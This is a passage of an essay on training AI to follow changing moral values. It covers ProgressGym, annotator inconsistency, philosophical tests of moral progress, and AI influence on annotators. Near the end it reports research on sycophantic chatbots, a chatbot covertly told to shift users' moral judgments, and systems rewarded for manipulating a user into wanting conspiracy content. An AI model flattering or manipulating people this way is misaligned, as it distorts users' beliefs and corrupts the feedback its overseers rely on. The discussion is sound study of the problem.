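The main objection to ProgressGym is that its prediction test rewards similarity to later centuries, whether or not those centuries had better values. The scoring program compares the trained model with the stand-ins for all nine centuries. For each century, it takes the model's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up the nine results.

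Suppose a model matches the 21st century perfectly and has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the other centuries. It gets the full 9 points, because the perfect match counts for every century. A model that matches the 13th century perfectly gets 7.4, because its perfect match counts only once. If history had run in the opposite order, the same program would give the full 9 points to the model that matches the 13th century.

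The LessWrong essay *for the past in some ways we are moral degenerates* explains why this is a problem. Values may seem to have improved over the centuries simply because they have moved closer to our own. The essay accepts that better treatment of people who were once treated badly, as with the decline of slavery, is real progress. But it argues that other values, such as honor and closeness to extended family, may have just drifted. Someone from an earlier century might be appalled at how rarely people now see their second cousins. A model that had moved away from that person's view would score higher on the prediction test whether the change was progress or drift.

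Qiu and colleagues call their approach "strictly value-neutral", with no prior assumptions about the direction of moral progress. This is true in the narrow sense that they didn't list correct values for the model to reach. It is also fair for the test that measures only whether a model keeps up with changing values. But they call the prediction score a "measure of progress", which assumes that later values are better. They also name the abolition of slavery as moral progress, and their method for coding answers identifies the "progressively-inclined" one. In the funding proposal, Qiu says that human values have undergone "huge, continual progress over the past millennium".

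Most readers will agree that slavery was wrong, and a benchmark needs a standard to compare its models with, but the algorithm can't use that agreement. It receives only a sequence of labels, so it would extend a trend toward cruelty the same way it would extend a trend toward abolition.

### How well the historical models reflect their periods

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. On some groups of questions, such as those on moral foundations, the profiles were similar across all nine centuries. The researchers suggest that basic morality may have been fairly stable, but the similarity could also come from Llama 3's modern pretraining, since every stand-in started from that model.

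One of the published examples supports the second explanation. The 13th-century model's answer to a question about the relation between God and the king was that in "many monarchies" the king "is often considered" to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval believer. The researchers also used a modern language model to clean the historical text and translate older English into modern English, which may have removed some differences between periods.

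If the stand-ins are too alike, a model could score well on the "following" test without learning much about moral change. The published results don't include a model that never changes, so it is hard to tell how much of DPO's score of 7.0 out of 8 comes from tracking moral change.

Later projects avoid modern pretraining by building models only from old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1930. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI tools to scan the pages because these can insert present-day facts. The same paper notes that telling a modern model to behave as if it were in an earlier period does not reliably remove its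 knowledge of later periods.

These models are not yet convincing substitutes for people of the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answer, but commercial models did better when they had to write answers themselves. No model was fully persuasive, though the researchers saw clear progress. Forecasting moral change would also require a series of such models with different cutoff dates.

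### Adjusting the speed of updates

Google DeepMind researchers have since studied the speed of updating in a simulation without language models. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, gave each simulated user a personal assistant that keeps its own model of the user's values. At each step the assistant updates this model:

new model = (1 − λ) · old model + λ · user's current values

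This is another form of time weighting. An update rate λ of 0.05 gives past values the same relative weights as a discount of 0.95. The users try to adapt to a changing social environment, but the assistant also pulls them toward its slightly outdated model of them. For one user and a steadily changing environment, the user's eventual lag, in time steps, is

lag = (α + λ) / (λ · w)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and w is how quickly the user adapts. With w at 0.05, a user without an assistant lags 20 steps behind. With the paper's default settings, in which α and λ are both 0.1, the lag doubles to 40 steps. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces it to 24, and lowering λ to 0.05 increases it to 60.

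Tomašev and colleagues propose "adaptive alignment", in which the assistant influences the user less and updates faster when the user is mismatched with the environment. In their simulation, this speeds up recovery after a sudden change in norms. In practice, a developer would have to estimate the mismatch from indirect signs, and the researchers warn that rapid updates could make the system swing back and forth.

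The simulation also assumes that the environment is changing for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish adaptive from harmful change. If a society were abandoning its protections for human rights, an assistant that kept older values might do some good, but the simulation would record only a loss.

These methods adjust how much each existing judgment counts, but none can introduce a new moral idea. Qiu and colleagues recognize this basic limit of forecasting from historical data, since new concepts seem to have driven much of past moral progress. No trend in older labels would have led to guidance on emotional reliance on chatbots, because nobody had been asked about it. Spizzirri's objection to retraining, that new labels still use the old concepts, also applies. Qiu and colleagues suggest using AI to help with moral philosophy, but ProgressGym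 doesn't test this.

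## Telling moral progress from noise and fashion

Giving newer labels more weight helps only if the newer judgments are worth following. An annotator who changes her answer may have found a good reason to change her mind, gone along with other people, or lost concentration. An experiment about kidney transplants provides the best direct evidence on how often moral choices change and how hard it is to tell why.

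### Repeated choices about kidneys

For *Moral Change or Noise?*, researchers at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognize them.

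The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often on the harder ones. In one hard comparison, patient A had waited two years longer and had no record of violent crime. Patient B had two convictions but also more children, and would gain more years of life.

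The upper figure is higher than it sounds because the study compares each answer with the person's own more frequent answer. Someone who picked at random all six times would differ from that answer only 34 percent of the time on average.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain why people changed their answers. They were less consistent when the options were nearly equal by their own standards and when they weighed more features, and slightly less consistent when they took longer to answer. A developer who dropped inconsistent annotators might therefore lose some of those who thought hardest.

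The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and checked how well the models from successive sessions agreed. They then split the participants at the median on both measures:

| Repeated answers | Models of the person's choices | People | Typical change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features, having started with a fairly simple approach |
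| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features, having started with a more complex approach |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept weighing many features, but changed how much each one counted |

These differences affected how well an AI model could learn a person's preferences. The researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict an answer that the person keeps changing. A GPT-2 model trained on many participants' choices together had a gap of only 5 points, but it did worse for all four groups. RLHF usually pools annotators in the same way, so its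 reward models may also predict individual preferences less accurately.

For the least stable group, the networks' errors also increased with the number of choices since training. The increase was small but significant for networks trained on three of the first four sessions. For networks trained on the first session, each doubling of later choices added less than one percentage point.

None of this shows how fast moral views change over decades. If 10 percent of people switch from A to B during a week and another 10 percent switch from B to A, individual answers look unstable while overall opinion stays the same. A population's answers could also stay consistent from week to week and still change a lot over 30 years. The researchers expect larger changes over longer periods. Their participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and doctors might behave differently.

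### Fatigue or reflection

Nearly half of the participants were in the two groups that came to rely on fewer features. A participant in one of these groups might start by weighing life expectancy, waiting time and dependents, and by the fifth session choose almost entirely by life expectancy. She may be tired and have found that one number is quicker to check, or she may have concluded after some 240 comparisons that years of life matter most.

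When an annotator's choices change, a developer should trust the earlier ones if she is tired and the later ones if she has thought the question through. But the recorded choices are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them which set to use. Giving recent labels more weight would preserve the results of reflection but also amplify the effects of fatigue. *Moral Change or Noise?* therefore recommends collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

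Participants who finished all five sessions of the study also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The mismatch between these ratings and their actual choices was largest in the two groups with stable answers, apparently because they used few features but still described others as relevant. This hints that some of them had not dropped those features deliberately, which would point to fatigue. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05), two other measures of the mismatch showed no significant difference, and people often misdescribe how they decide.

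Repeated questions can at least separate passing slips from lasting switches. Suppose annotators see the same comparison twice in one session and again two years later. If everyone is equally prone to slips, and one slip doesn't make another more likely, then

share who switched = (D₂ − D₁) / (1 − 2·D₁)

where D₁ is the share of people whose two answers within a session differ, and D₂ is the share whose answers two years apart differ. If D₁ is 18 percent and D₂ is 26 percent, about 12.5 percent of annotators have switched. The estimate doesn't say whether they had a reason.

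### Two attitudes with the same labels

Imagine two questions on which annotators divide evenly. One is whether advice on getting rid of mice should recommend snap traps or glue traps. The other is whether a gentle or a stern message to a brother who owes money is better. Over two years, support for the snap traps and for the gentle message grows at the same rate, and then the two attitudes part ways:

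| Support for | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gentle message | 50% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| The snap traps | 50% | 55% | 60% | 70% |

In year two, the developer has the same percentages with the same dates for both questions, so any method that uses only these labels must treat the questions alike. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the more popular answer a lead of 0.41 points on each question. Time weighting would raise both leads equally. A straight-line forecast would predict 70 percent for both, which is right for the traps and 20 percentage points too high for the message.

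Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, expresses the problem exactly:

odds that a rise will last, given the labels = odds before seeing the labels × P(labels if it lasts) / P(labels if it doesn't)

A lasting change and a passing one would have produced the same labels, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. A developer who first thought a lasting change three times as likely as a passing one would still think so after reading every label.

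In practice the fraction might not be exactly 1. For example, fads might usually grow faster than lasting changes. But a developer could learn that only from a record of many earlier shifts with known outcomes, which the labels on mousetraps don't contain.

Collecting more labels can show that a change in moral judgments is not due to chance, but even a million annotators would not show whether the change will last. With 40 randomly chosen annotators at each date, the standard error of the change is about 11 percentage points, so a rise of 10 points could easily be chance. About 200 annotators at each date would reduce the standard error to 5 points.

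Waiting until year four would show that one rise has lasted longer than the other. The longer rise could still reverse in year five, just as American support for same-sex marriage started to fall after growing for decades.

How long a change lasts is also weak evidence of its cause. Conformity can keep a view in place for generations, and people can abandon a well-justified one. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue that when harsh conditions return, societies can lose some of the concern for outsiders they had gained. A later fall in support therefore doesn't prove the earlier rise was fashion.

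A lasting change can also be for the worse. If approval of torturing prisoners rose from 50 to 70 percent and stayed there, the labels would show the same pattern as those on mousetraps. Tomašev and colleagues count keeping up with change as success in their simulation, but they acknowledge that resisting a social trend may sometimes be morally necessary.

A general theory of history could change the prior probability that a change in moral judgments is progress. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer argues that certain mechanisms consistently push societies toward moral improvement, which would be some reason to trust lasting changes. Buchanan and Powell, by contrast, see no uniform tendency toward progress, even in how many beings people care about, according to the review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Either theory gives only weak guidance about a change in judgments on one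 question over two years.

### Looking at how the change came about

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it, without assuming in advance which norm is better. If people changed a norm because they learned something, that is a reason to believe the new norm is better.

Annotators may have come to favor snap traps because they care more about mice or because the traps became cheaper, and we can't tell which from the labels. Buchanan and Powell draw a similar distinction about murder, which became roughly fifty times rarer in Europe over five and a half centuries. They argue that if governments and markets merely gave people selfish reasons to keep the peace, the decline was a moral improvement but not moral progress in the full sense, because nobody's moral judgment or motivation had to get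 better.

Philosophers suggest several signs that a change is progress. Each requires data that ordinary labels lack, and each depends on a moral premise:

| Sign of progress | Data a developer would need | Moral premise |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | What annotators knew, and how they judge after learning more | Judgments based on true beliefs deserve more trust |
| Greater consistency | The same person's answers to related cases, with her reasons | Similar cases call for similar treatment |
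| Less bias and exclusion | Annotators' own interests, and the judgments of the people affected | Having less power doesn't make someone's complaint count for less |
| Survival under open argument | Private answers before a discussion, just after it and months later | Views that survive fair argument are more likely to be right |
| Wider moral concern | Whose interests each answer takes into account | The interests of those newly included matter |

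### Information and consistency

Suppose many people don't know that a mouse on a glue trap can take hours to die. A developer could ask new annotators what they know about traps, then give a random half a page explaining how each kind kills. If the half without the page splits evenly and the half with it favors snap traps 60 to 40, better information could account for the whole rise. If reading the page makes no difference even to people who knew nothing beforehand, the rise probably has another cause.

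The choice of facts matters, however. A page about the diseases mice carry might move annotators toward whichever trap catches more of them.

People can learn some facts only by living under a new rule. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery as experiments of this kind, in which people disagreed about what was being tested. A plantation owner might have judged free labor by the size of the sugar crop, and a freed worker by whether she could refuse a job. Anderson argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected helps design and interpret them. A developer who judges advice by its results must also decide whose measure of success to use.

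Consistency is easier to test. Buchanan and Powell count it as part of better moral reasoning, which is one of their ten types of moral progress. But people can resolve an inconsistency badly, as the annotator in 1958 might have done. Someone who condemns the slow killing of a stray cat but doesn't mind a mouse dying slowly on a glue trap could become consistent by no longer caring about the cat.

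Another problem with consistency is that the people with the most stable answers in the kidney experiment tended to use the fewest features. A participant who always gave the kidney to the lighter drinker would have been perfectly consistent whenever the patients' drinking differed, but would have ignored nearly everything that mattered. Consistency counts for more if the person has also considered the relevant facts.

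### Bias, exclusion and open argument

People who benefit from an unfair arrangement tend to misjudge those it harms. Buchanan and Powell illustrate this with a letter, preserved by Tocqueville, from a pre-Revolutionary French aristocrat. She writes to her daughter as a loving grandmother, then approves of the torture and execution of a local tax protester and the hanging of 13 others.

Comparing groups of annotators can help reveal milder kinds of bias. Suppose labels shift toward sterner messages to tenants who are behind on rent. If the shift appears among annotators who are landlords but not among those who are tenants, self-interest is a likely explanation. A developer could check this only by knowing which annotators are landlords and which are tenants, and having enough of both.

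Hiring more tenants might still not be enough, because they may have come to believe that people who fall behind deserve harsh words. Kitcher's *A method for moral progress* (2022) distinguishes this kind of false consciousness, where oppressed people accept society's view of them and don't complain, from exclusion, where they complain but others ignore them.

Social conditions can also make false beliefs look true. Buchanan and Powell point out that when a society denies women an education, they have few chances to show what they can do, which seems to confirm the belief that they are less capable. Some progress may therefore have to happen before people can reliably judge whether more would be good.

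By Kitcher's own test, a change is progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of justified solutions to moral problems. A solution is justified if an ideal conversation would endorse it, meaning one that includes the perspectives of everyone affected, uses the best available information, and has participants who engage with one another. *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"* (Kellogg, 2022) lists the 11 principles of this method.

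No dataset can contain an endless series of ideal conversations, but a developer could approximate one. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* reports that Kitcher considers France's Citizens' Convention on Climate a good start. Kitcher also wants such conversations to represent future generations, so presumably someone could represent animals such as mice too.

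Suppose ten separate groups discuss mousetraps, and nine of them move toward snap traps. If each group were equally likely to move either way, nine or more would move toward snap traps only about 1 percent of the time, so this result would be good evidence of a systematic cause. That cause might still be a fashion they all shared before they arrived, so the groups should come from different places and age groups. Participants may also go along with the loudest person in the room, so the developer would need their private answers months later as well.

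Critics object that moral progress has often come from power, with little conversation. Kellogg quotes a commentator on Kitcher's lectures who argues that oppressed people mostly had to seize power from those who dominated them. Kellogg thinks conflict can change habits that talk does not. For instance, American debate about assisted dying changed after Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who had helped patients die, was prosecuted and imprisoned. Anderson (2013) also argues that open challenges to existing moral and legal principles play a critical role in moral learning.

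This is a good objection to requiring that a change begin in calm discussion, but a weaker one to testing the change through discussion afterward. Women won the vote through a long political fight, and people can still ask whether the arguments against women's suffrage hold up when women take part in the discussion.

### Wider moral concern

The last sign of progress is the easiest to measure. A language model could tag whose interests each answer considers, and the developer could check whether annotators increasingly prefer answers that consider the mice's interests.

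However, Buchanan and Powell deny that wider moral concern is progress in itself. Their counterexample is treating a sacred object as if it had interests, which can place serious burdens on people who do have interests. They accept that wrongly excluding someone will often do more harm than wrongly including something.

Moral progress can make people either stricter or more permissive. Buchanan and Powell count as progress both the acceptance of interracial marriage and the rejection of cat burning, which was a public entertainment in 16th-century Paris. A developer therefore can't identify progress just by checking whether the labels have become stricter or more permissive.

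Wider concern also comes closest to assuming the answer, which Anderson wants to avoid. Someone who thinks a mouse's suffering doesn't matter can accept that annotators now know more about glue traps and still deny that their new preference is an improvement. More data about annotators won't settle that disagreement, so the developer has to state and defend the premise that mice matter. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) raises the same difficulty for all judgments of progress, since even people who accept that moral standards exist have to decide which ones to apply.

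Buchanan and Powell recommend treating any such standard as provisional, because people today have no good reason to think they have escaped the kinds of error their ancestors made. They also judge progress in particular respects rather than overall, because a society can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. A developer could likewise decide question by question whether newer labels should replace older ones, stating a reason each time. It could then adopt the new labels on mousetraps and keep the old ones on torture, even if the labels on both had changed by the same amount.

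## When annotators have been influenced by AI

If new labels agree with old ones, people may still hold the same view, or they may have picked it up from chatbots. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, many annotators have spent years using models trained on earlier labels, and their choices now train the next models. Developers who compare new labels with old ones usually treat the new ones as independent evidence of what people think, which was a fairly safe assumption before ChatGPT.

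AI can affect labels if annotators consult a chatbot while they work, or if ordinary chatbot use changes what they believe. In the earlier example about the dog that died, 60 percent of annotators wanted the man to tell his mother now, and training with β at 0.1 produced a model that gave this advice 98 percent of the time. Suppose 30 percent of the next annotators ask that model and copy its choice. Support in the new labels rises to 71 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Copying at this rate can never raise support above 72 percent, because the other 70 percent of annotators still judge for themselves.

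Now suppose nobody copies, but between batches the chatbot persuades one in ten of the people who disagree with it. Support rises to 64 percent after one round and 76 percent after five, and keeps rising toward 100. A search for cheating would find nothing, because every annotator is giving a sincere opinion.

### Annotators who consult chatbots

The first estimates of how many crowd workers use language models date from 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers on Mechanical Turk summarize research abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46 percent used a model. In a follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated around 30 percent. Asking workers not to use a model and showing them the text as an image, which made it harder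 to copy, cut the estimate from 28 to 16 percent. Of 31 workers whom the strictest checks caught using a model, only 11 admitted it.

Newer figures vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. In the basic version of the survey, this was 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk. Organized fraud may explain part of the Mechanical Turk figure, since 41 percent of participants there had closely related internet addresses. On Prolific, a simple request to avoid AI reduced the number flagged from four to zero, but each group had only 50 people.

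Anthropic recruited its 2022 RLHF annotators mainly through Mechanical Turk. A developer who recruited there today without selecting workers carefully could get mostly judgments generated by a chatbot.

These studies involved writing, but annotators give a preference label with a click. AI use is harder to detect there, because a click has no chatbot style and requires no pasting. It may also be less common, since clicking takes little effort. But annotators have to read both answers first, and someone with two 600-word answers and a short deadline has a reason to ask a chatbot which is better. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

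Some people hired to train commercial models have used AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that companies working for OpenAI have dismissed several contractors for this. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, prohibits the use of language models in its contracts and says it removes anyone it catches. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but there is no overall figure.

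Reviewers on these projects look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, but speed may not be a reliable sign. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than everyone else, with a median of 607 seconds compared with 372, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Some annotators may consult a model with permission. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* guidelines for human annotators contained sentences about using language models. The team removed those sentences when it gave the guidelines to a model acting as judge.

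AI can change annotators' labels even when they use it openly and under supervision. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers tagged the themes in excerpts from community conversations, for example about vaccines. Those who saw tags suggested by a language model accepted so many of them that the overall distribution of tags changed significantly. They also reported more confidence, but worked no faster. Language models appeared more accurate when the researchers scored them against the assisted tags. A developer who tested a reward model on labels made with AI help could overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

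### Chatbot influence on moral judgments

AI can also influence annotators who follow the rules. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers on both sides. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking about a runaway trolley. When the only way to save five people was to push a stranger off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority's judgment. The advice had almost the same effect whether or not participants knew it came from a chatbot.

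Eighty percent said they would have judged the same way without the advice. This can't be true of all of them, because the judgments they said they would have made without it also differed according to the advice they had read. But Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified the advice and its source, and people who paid less attention may have been less affected. The experiment also measured only immediate judgments.

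A chatbot's advice may influence people much as human advice does. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports effects similar to those of expert advice in two studies with 1,925 participants, though some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions, did not change. In *Robots in the moral loop*, military cadets moved from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale after advice to minimize deaths. A robot adviser had about the same effect as a human one.

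Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found changes in people's moral judgments that were still present about two weeks after they talked with a chatbot. The 53 participants, whose average age was 23, used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings, and other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

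| Chatbot's aim | People | Rating before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgment | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| No moral discussion | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. The paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken just after the conversation.

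The design also has a weakness. The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way when people are asked again, even if nobody argues with them. The control ratings might not have shown this drift because they already averaged near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the drift as an explanation. Even so, their chatbot was instructed to persuade, which makes it different from one that someone asks for help with a text message.

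*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, a flattering model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers higher in quality.

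This result links a chatbot's influence on people's moral views to the labels they give. Suppose a flattering chatbot tells the woman whose brother owes her 800 dollars that she has every right to be angry. She becomes more certain of it and rates the answer highly. If a developer trains on her rating, the next model will be more likely to say the same to other people, including some who work as annotators.

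None of these experiments measured a change in a whole population's morals, and the longest follow-up on moral judgments was about two weeks. Effects on factual beliefs can last longer. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

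A small influence could matter more if it repeatedly feeds back into the AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines this with a mathematical model of one AI and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps receiving new, noisy observations of it, so without the AI everyone would eventually get the right answer. The people don't talk to each other. They tell the AI what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports the result to them.

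A person combines her own evidence with the AI's belief like this:

new estimate = (p · own estimate + λ₂ · q · AI's estimate) / (p + λ₂ · q)

Here p is the precision of her own evidence (how certain it makes her), q is the precision the AI reports, and λ₂ is how much she trusts the AI. The AI combines people's beliefs in the same way, giving each person a weight of λ₁. This is a sensible way to combine independent sources, but the AI's belief isn't independent of hers.

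Suppose a person has evidence with a precision of 10. She shares her belief with an AI that has no evidence of its own, and both weights are 1. The AI returns her own estimate with a precision of 10. She takes this as confirmation, so her belief now has a precision of 20, although she has learned nothing and has only counted her evidence twice. When the AI receives this stronger belief and returns it, she counts the same evidence a third time and reaches 30.

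With more people, the effect can feed on itself. If the AI's precision rises by one unit, each person's rises by λ₂. The AI hears this from all N − 1 people, so its own precision rises by a further (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The group's beliefs are certain to settle on the truth if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ ≤ 1

If each round trip between the AI and the people multiplies the repeated evidence by more than 1, the probability that the group converges on the truth is zero. With 101 agents, meaning one AI and 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold. At 0.11, each round trip multiplies the repeated evidence by 1.21, so it grows almost sevenfold after ten trips. At 0.09, it shrinks to about an eighth over the same ten trips. Above the threshold, people keep making new observations, but these add precision at a steady rate while the repeated evidence grows exponentially. The group becomes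 certain of an answer that depends too heavily on its early errors.

The threshold looks alarmingly low partly because the AI gives each person the same weight regardless of group size. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. If the AI gave each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, as in an ordinary average, the product would equal λ₂, and false agreement would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

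Collecting more labels with the same 60-to-40 split doesn't widen the gap in scores, so in that respect the reward model behaves like an average. But RLHF adds overconfidence later, when a low β turns that split into near-uniform advice. The mathematical model also assumes that moral questions have true answers, which not everyone accepts. The double counting doesn't depend on that assumption, since people can become more certain of any view by hearing their own opinions repeated back to them.

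The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The copies started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy, which the prompts presented as an expert, summarized everyone's opinions, and the 100 copies then revised their own. On each of the four topics, opinions gathered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9. This shows that the loop can produce agreement among copies of one model told to trust an authority, but real people also argue with their friends and learn from other sources.

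### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, which contains about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, kept the 2.5 percent most related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. They then checked whether the trend in diversity changed abruptly when the site switched to a new GPT version, because most other influences, such as the growing popularity of chatbots, should change more smoothly.

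On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers suggest that users may have learned to take advantage of a versatile tool. In a separate analysis of the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

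The timing alone can't show that a feedback loop caused the drops, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways and people may use it for different tasks. The argument also holds only if the new versions learned from data like WildChat's. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred, and suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments. What people type is also only loosely related to what they would choose as annotators, since a user can ask about fewer moral subjects without changing her mind about any of them.

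### Choosing between earlier and later preferences

A developer who knew exactly how AI had changed people's preferences would still have to decide which preferences to train on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see them all the time.

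Suppose the system tries to satisfy whatever Bob wants at each moment. Showing him the first theory scores −100, because he still dislikes it, but each later theory scores +100. By the third, the total is positive, so the system scores higher by converting him.

Judging everything by his later preferences is worse, because his original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this option because annotators judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. An answer can earn a higher rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

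His initial preferences would protect him if he started out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he was already a believer when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would try to keep him one and draw him back if he began to have doubts. Initial preferences can also cause harm without locking anyone in. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet. The system encourages him until he becomes one, and he finds he hates it.

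Retraining doesn't necessarily help, because once the system has changed Bob, he will sincerely ask for more of the same. ProgressGym's co-evolving test simulates a similar loop. The researchers compare eight objectives, and each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful. One of the cautious objectives allows only outcomes that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, this would prevent the system from doing anything.

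### Looking for less influenced judgments

Another of the eight objectives uses the preferences people would have had without the AI. Nobody can observe those directly, but a developer could try to approximate them by recruiting annotators who rarely use chatbots. Such people probably differ from others in other ways too. Veselovsky and colleagues found, for example, that older workers were less likely to use a language model. If a low-exposure pool had the same views as Americans aged 55 and over, it would understate support for same-sex marriage by 13 points in Gallup's 2026 poll, or about nine years of change at the average rate since 1996. AI would also still influence the pool's members indirectly, through their friends and the articles they read.

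This approach would also discard good influence. Suppose an annotator learned from a chatbot that a mouse can take hours to die on a glue trap, and now prefers snap traps. She has a new reason for her preference, so the change isn't a matter of fashion. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that relying on people's natural development means giving up on AI helping them improve their own preferences.

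Archived labels avoid some of these problems. Annotators made the labels in HH-RLHF before ChatGPT existed, and a developer could show the same pairs of answers to new annotators and compare the labels. But the archive doesn't cover newer questions, such as whether a chatbot should keep a lonely man company, and its labels came from a narrow pool of annotators working with vague definitions. Those annotators weren't free of AI influence either, since they were chatting with Anthropic's model as they worked. If the old and new labels differed, the developer still couldn't tell from the comparison alone what caused the change.

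To help identify the cause, a developer might ask annotators how often they use chatbots, which ones they use, and whether they have discussed the subject of the comparison with one. If support for the gentle message to the brother has risen by 10 points since 2022 among both heavy and light users, direct chatbot use probably explains little of the rise. If support has risen by 10 points among heavy users and hardly at all among light users, AI influence is more plausible, though the developer would still need to compare people of similar age and education.

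Such records depend on honest and accurate answers. None of the 150 Prolific participants in Xu and Malkin's study admitted using AI for the survey, even though the researchers had told them it wouldn't affect their pay. Even annotators who report their chatbot use honestly may not know how much it has influenced them, as the trolley experiment suggests. Recording keystrokes would catch some copying, but it would add to the surveillance that workers already object to and would miss their conversations with chatbots at home.

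A randomized test would give clearer evidence. The developer could have half of the annotators discuss a subject with the current model before labeling, while the other half discuss something unrelated. On an evenly divided question, the test would need about 1,570 people in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point effect, far more than the 40 or so who labeled for InstructGPT. It would measure only the effect of one more conversation, because both halves would already have used chatbots for years.
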